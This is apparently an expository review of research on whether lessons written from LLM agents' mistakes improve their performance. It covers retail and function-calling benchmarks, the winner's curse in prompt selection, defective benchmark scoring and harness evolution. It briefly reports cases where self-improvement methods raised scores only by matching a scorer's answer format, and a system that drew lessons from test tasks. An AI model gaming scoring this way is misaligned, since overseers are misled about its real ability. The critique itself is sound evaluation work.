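The no-evidence search produced 6.5 of the 10.5 points, or about 60% (gains are calculated from unrounded scores). Reading the mistakes added 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 5.7. That gain is very unlikely to be chance, but it is smaller than the 5 points the researchers had set as worthwhile. Without the no-evidence search as a control, all 10.5 points would have been attributed to reading the mistakes, 2.6 times what it added.

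The search's entire gain came from one of the three tasks, the one whose rule appeared in the teacher's task description. If the tasks were equally large, accuracy on that task rose by almost 20 points and the other two did not improve on average. The teacher may have done little more than pass on a rule it already had, instead of finding good rules by trial and error as the word "search" suggests.

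The 4.0 points also measure less than people usually mean by learning from mistakes, because Mitra and Saluja told both writers the target rules. Neither had to discover what the shop wanted, but the attempts could help the teacher phrase the rules so that a small model would follow them. That help is still relevant to a company with a written policy. Mistakes could be more useful where nobody has stated the rule, because a writer who can't see them would have nothing to pass on.

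### The same lessons in full conversations

Mitra and Saluja then tested the lessons on the official retail part of τ²-bench, where the agent handles the whole conversation. The agent attempted 114 tasks four times each and succeeded in 82.9% of attempts without lessons and 81.6% with them. The difference was −1.3 points (interval −5.9 to +3.3), so the test shows no improvement but doesn't rule out a gain of a few points. On the 40 tasks they hadn't used in development, the difference was −0.6 points.

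The agent did follow at least one lesson. It changed an order's items before its address in 6 conversations without lessons and in none with them. But those 6 were only 1.3% of the 456 conversations, so correcting this error could add at most about 1.3 points. The earlier test put the agent at a difficult decision every time, whereas that decision may rarely arise in a full conversation. In a full conversation, the agent can also recover from a poor decision later, which the earlier test didn't allow.

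ALTK-Evolve, an IBM Research system that Mitra and Saluja discuss, produced a more favourable result. Notes from GPT-4.1's own attempts at retail tasks raised its score, the chance of succeeding in all four trials, from 57.5% to 67.5% on 40 held-out tasks. The gain equals four tasks, and IBM did not compare these notes with notes written without evidence from attempts. A member of the ALTK-Evolve team also reported that the program took lessons from test tasks by default.

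### Why a selected lesson can fail on new tasks

In a separate experiment, Mitra and Saluja tested lessons individually on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where an agent carries out a series of requests by calling functions. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters wrote eight lessons from records of the agent's attempts. The no-evidence version of the writer received the functions' documentation instead. The researchers switched each lesson on or off at random over many runs on 60 tasks. A lesson passed if it seemed to help without much risk of harm.

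None of the eight lessons from attempts passed. One lesson from the no-evidence search passed. It was "when the current directory is unknown, call pwd", where pwd is a command that shows which folder the agent is working in. Its estimated gain was 4.9 points, but on 240 held-out tasks the gain was −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +3.1.

Selection makes this kind of disappointment likely. A candidate can score best because it is good or because it was lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new tasks. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how large the effect should be. Suppose that four new notes are all exactly as good as the old one, and that each changes whether the answer is right on a tenth of the questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the four will appear to improve accuracy by about

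1.03 × √(0.1 / n),

where n is the number of questions used for selection and 1.03 is the average of the highest of four draws from a standard bell curve. This comes to 8 points with 16 questions and 2 points with 256, although no note is better than the old one.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a version if it scored better. When 16 questions were used to select versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They found that the validation scores GEPA, the prompt optimiser, uses to choose a prompt were inflated in the same way. The next table compares the gain on 16 validation questions with the gain on 600 held-out ones. The TREC task is to sort questions into types, and the Banking77 task is to sort messages from bank customers.

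| GEPA's starting prompt | Task | Gain on validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Basic | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Basic | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA's own best | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA's own best | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The winner's curse affects what a developer sees during optimisation, but not GEPA's published results, which come from separate test questions. It also can't explain the 4.0-point gain, because the 2,997 retail decisions were separate from the selection data.

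Another result from Hu and Tang suggests that repeated revision adds little. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a one-sentence instruction, its first round of rewriting produced 90 to 112% of the final gain (above 100% means that later rounds reduced the gain). The model saw four failures in each round, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done without them. But much of the gain may have come from replacing a very short instruction with a fuller one.

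Some of the rejected lessons may still have been useful. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) generated 100 notes for a set of command-line tasks and ran each note 16 times per task. Some notes were better than others, and choosing the best one for each task gave a success rate about 3 percentage points higher than if all 100 had been equally good. Yet the usual selection methods, which use one or two runs per note, picked the better of two notes only about half the time. So one of the eight BFCL lessons could have a small benefit that the test missed.

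More careful selection can make a large difference. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, grouped an agent's lessons into blocks and switched whole blocks on or off at random during practice tasks. Success averaged 54.1% without notes, 55.5% with all of them and 66.9% with the blocks this method kept. When the agent chose the lessons itself, success was 53.8%. These results strongly support measuring each lesson's effect, but they do not show whether notes written without the agent's experience would have done as well after the same selection.

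### The neutral note

On the held-out BFCL tasks, Mitra and Saluja also tried a note that only describes the situation: the agent can call functions, the user will make one or more requests in turn, and the agent should handle each request and then reply. This neutral note raised the score by 4.5 points over no note (interval 0.7 to 8.4). The lesson that had passed selection added nothing, and the eight lessons from attempts added 0.5 points.

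The researchers had planned to measure the neutral note's effect as a secondary result, and noticed only afterwards that it did better than the lessons. They did not correct the interval for the number of comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

It is also unclear what the neutral note changed. Any added text may make the agent behave differently, and the note added a system message, whereas the standard BFCL setup has no system message for notes. But the lessons also added a system message and gained almost nothing, so this explanation only works if the lessons also did harm that cancelled the benefit. Alternatively, the note may not be neutral. Its instruction to use the functions and then reply could stop an agent from replying too early, even though it teaches no procedure for any particular task.

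*VibeMemBench* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from irrelevant text. When three coding models were given a passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software, their solve rates were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no passage. All three intervals include zero, so the passage may have had no effect. Together with the BFCL lessons, this makes it unlikely that added text helps agents in general.

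### Correct answers that a benchmark marks wrong

Mitra and Saluja had two model-based reviewers check the BFCL tasks without seeing the agent's responses. The reviewers judged 146 of the 240 held-out tasks defective, almost always because the scoring program would mark a correct response wrong. The two reviewers agreed closely (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Mitra and Saluja finalized the list of defects before looking at the test results, so they couldn't choose exclusions that favoured one method.

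On the remaining 94 tasks, the neutral note's gain fell to 3.4 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +9.1. With either set of lessons, the model scored about 6 points lower than with no note, though neither loss was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The official scores did not show this possible loss, and they are a poor measure of how well any of these notes works.

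Notes based on mistakes can also be wrong because of defective scoring. If a benchmark marks a correct attempt wrong, the note may explain an error that the agent never made. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Yusen Hu, 2026) examined 74 tasks that agents often failed on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and only 35 also showed evidence of a fault in the agent. Because these tasks were selected for frequent failure, they don't show how common defects are overall, but methods for correcting recurring errors are used on frequent failures too.

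Notes can also raise scores merely by fitting how answers are scored. Zeng and colleagues examined large gains from methods such as GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, a version of SkillOpt. For each gain, they took the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible and added it alone to the original prompt. This recovered a median of 90% of the gain, typically because the rule matched an answer format that the scoring program required. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

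A developer can often write a useful instruction without studying any failures. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts. An 18-word human-written instruction to give the shortest answer from the text raised the score by 66.2 points. Without it, 96.1% of the model's responses already contained a correct answer, usually inside a full sentence that the scoring program marked wrong. The same instruction was the starting text for Trace2Skill, a method that learns from successful and failed attempts. On most of the paper's nine benchmarks, Trace2Skill kept its human-written starting text because it found nothing that did better in validation.

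### Spending the same budget on more attempts

Writing and testing notes takes many runs of the agent, which could instead be used to solve the tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) compares these two uses of runs by comparing harness evolution with parallel sampling. A harness is everything around the model, including its prompt, notes, tools and control code. In harness evolution, a model reviews earlier attempts and revises the harness over several rounds. In parallel sampling, the agent makes several independent attempts with the original harness and submits one.

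Wang and colleagues gave both methods a budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The table shows average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. For the first column of scores, the model had to judge its own attempts. For the second, the benchmark's tests showed which attempts had succeeded.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
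|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling, best of five | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Evolved harness, best of five | not reported | 79.0 |

With tests, the fair comparison is between the two best-of-five results, where parallel sampling leads by 3 points. The evolved harness gained only about 2 points with a single attempt, so most of its apparent improvement came from making more attempts.

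This comparison leaves out the main economic argument for notes, which is that a developer can write them once and reuse them, while parallel sampling takes five attempts on every new task. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution. A test with 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, but a gain that small would matter only to someone with many similar tasks.

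The results were much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could update its notes, and 77.5 when it could also write new tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups. The agents used what they learned on the same game, so this isn't evidence of transfer to new tasks. The scores do suggest that notes from experience are more useful when the agent starts without the rules and the game gives constant feedback. Both retail writers started with the rules, so the agent's experience had less to add.

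### The missing controls in FLEx

The FLEx study includes a partial control, in which GPT-4o mini summarizes correct solutions instead of error explanations. This version gained almost nothing on average. If writing many summaries and choosing one were enough, it should have gained more, so the result supports the view that explanations matter. The control is only partial because the solutions belong to questions that the model got wrong, and so they still indicate where the model has trouble. A true no-evidence search would write its notes without that information.

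Avsian and colleagues don't report a search that leaves out the model's mistakes. To run one, they could give GPT-4o mini a description of each benchmark and some randomly chosen questions, and have it write 50 summaries using the same five instructions. Choosing among them would be harder, because the score J depends on the explained mistakes. A fair test could choose summaries from both versions of the search by their accuracy on the same training questions, which would show how much the mistakes help in writing the summaries.

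The outcome would probably differ by benchmark. ReasonIF has six known kinds of instruction, so someone who had read its description could write "keep every step of your reasoning in the required format" without seeing any errors. This resembles the retail task with a stated rule, where the no-evidence search did well. On CounterBench, the useful advice includes how to treat "or" in a chain of causes. A person who knows causal reasoning could write this advice in advance, but might not guess that a model needs it.

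The study also did not test a neutral note in place of the prefix, one that would describe the task and repeat the request for the answer tags. This test would be most informative on GSM8K, where the larger Qwen models' scores with FLEx were about the same as those Alibaba had reported with a different ordinary prompt.

### Is the prefix's advice the reason for the change?

A study has to measure both the model's score and the behaviour that a warning targets. A model that makes fewer errors after a warning may not have followed it, since the score also rose with the neutral note, which warned against nothing. In the retail conversations, the agent did stop changing items before addresses, but its success rate did not improve.

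Comparing parts of a note can also help identify the cause. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's notes into four parts and improved one at a time. On household tasks in ALFWorld, a frozen model with 7 billion weights succeeded 64.2% of the time with the original notes. Improving only the rules for checking and correcting its actions, such as not repeating an action that had no effect, raised this to 76.1%. Improving any one of the other parts, which covered the agent's role, strategy and answer format, made no significant difference.

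This result suggests that the content of the rules mattered, not just the presence of text, provided that the other parts were not empty. The optimiser left them empty in some runs. But a second run that gave the checking rules twice the budget gained 8.2 points instead of 11.9, and that gain was not statistically significant.

For FLEx, a researcher could test whether a model uses each rule by removing one rule at a time from a finished prefix. The CounterBench summary described earlier has five rules. One of them is that either cause is enough when a question joins two causes with "or". If the model uses that rule, removing it should bring back errors on questions with "or" and have little effect on other questions. Testing all five shortened versions on the 1,000 CounterBench questions would require 5,000 answers from each model but no new explanations.
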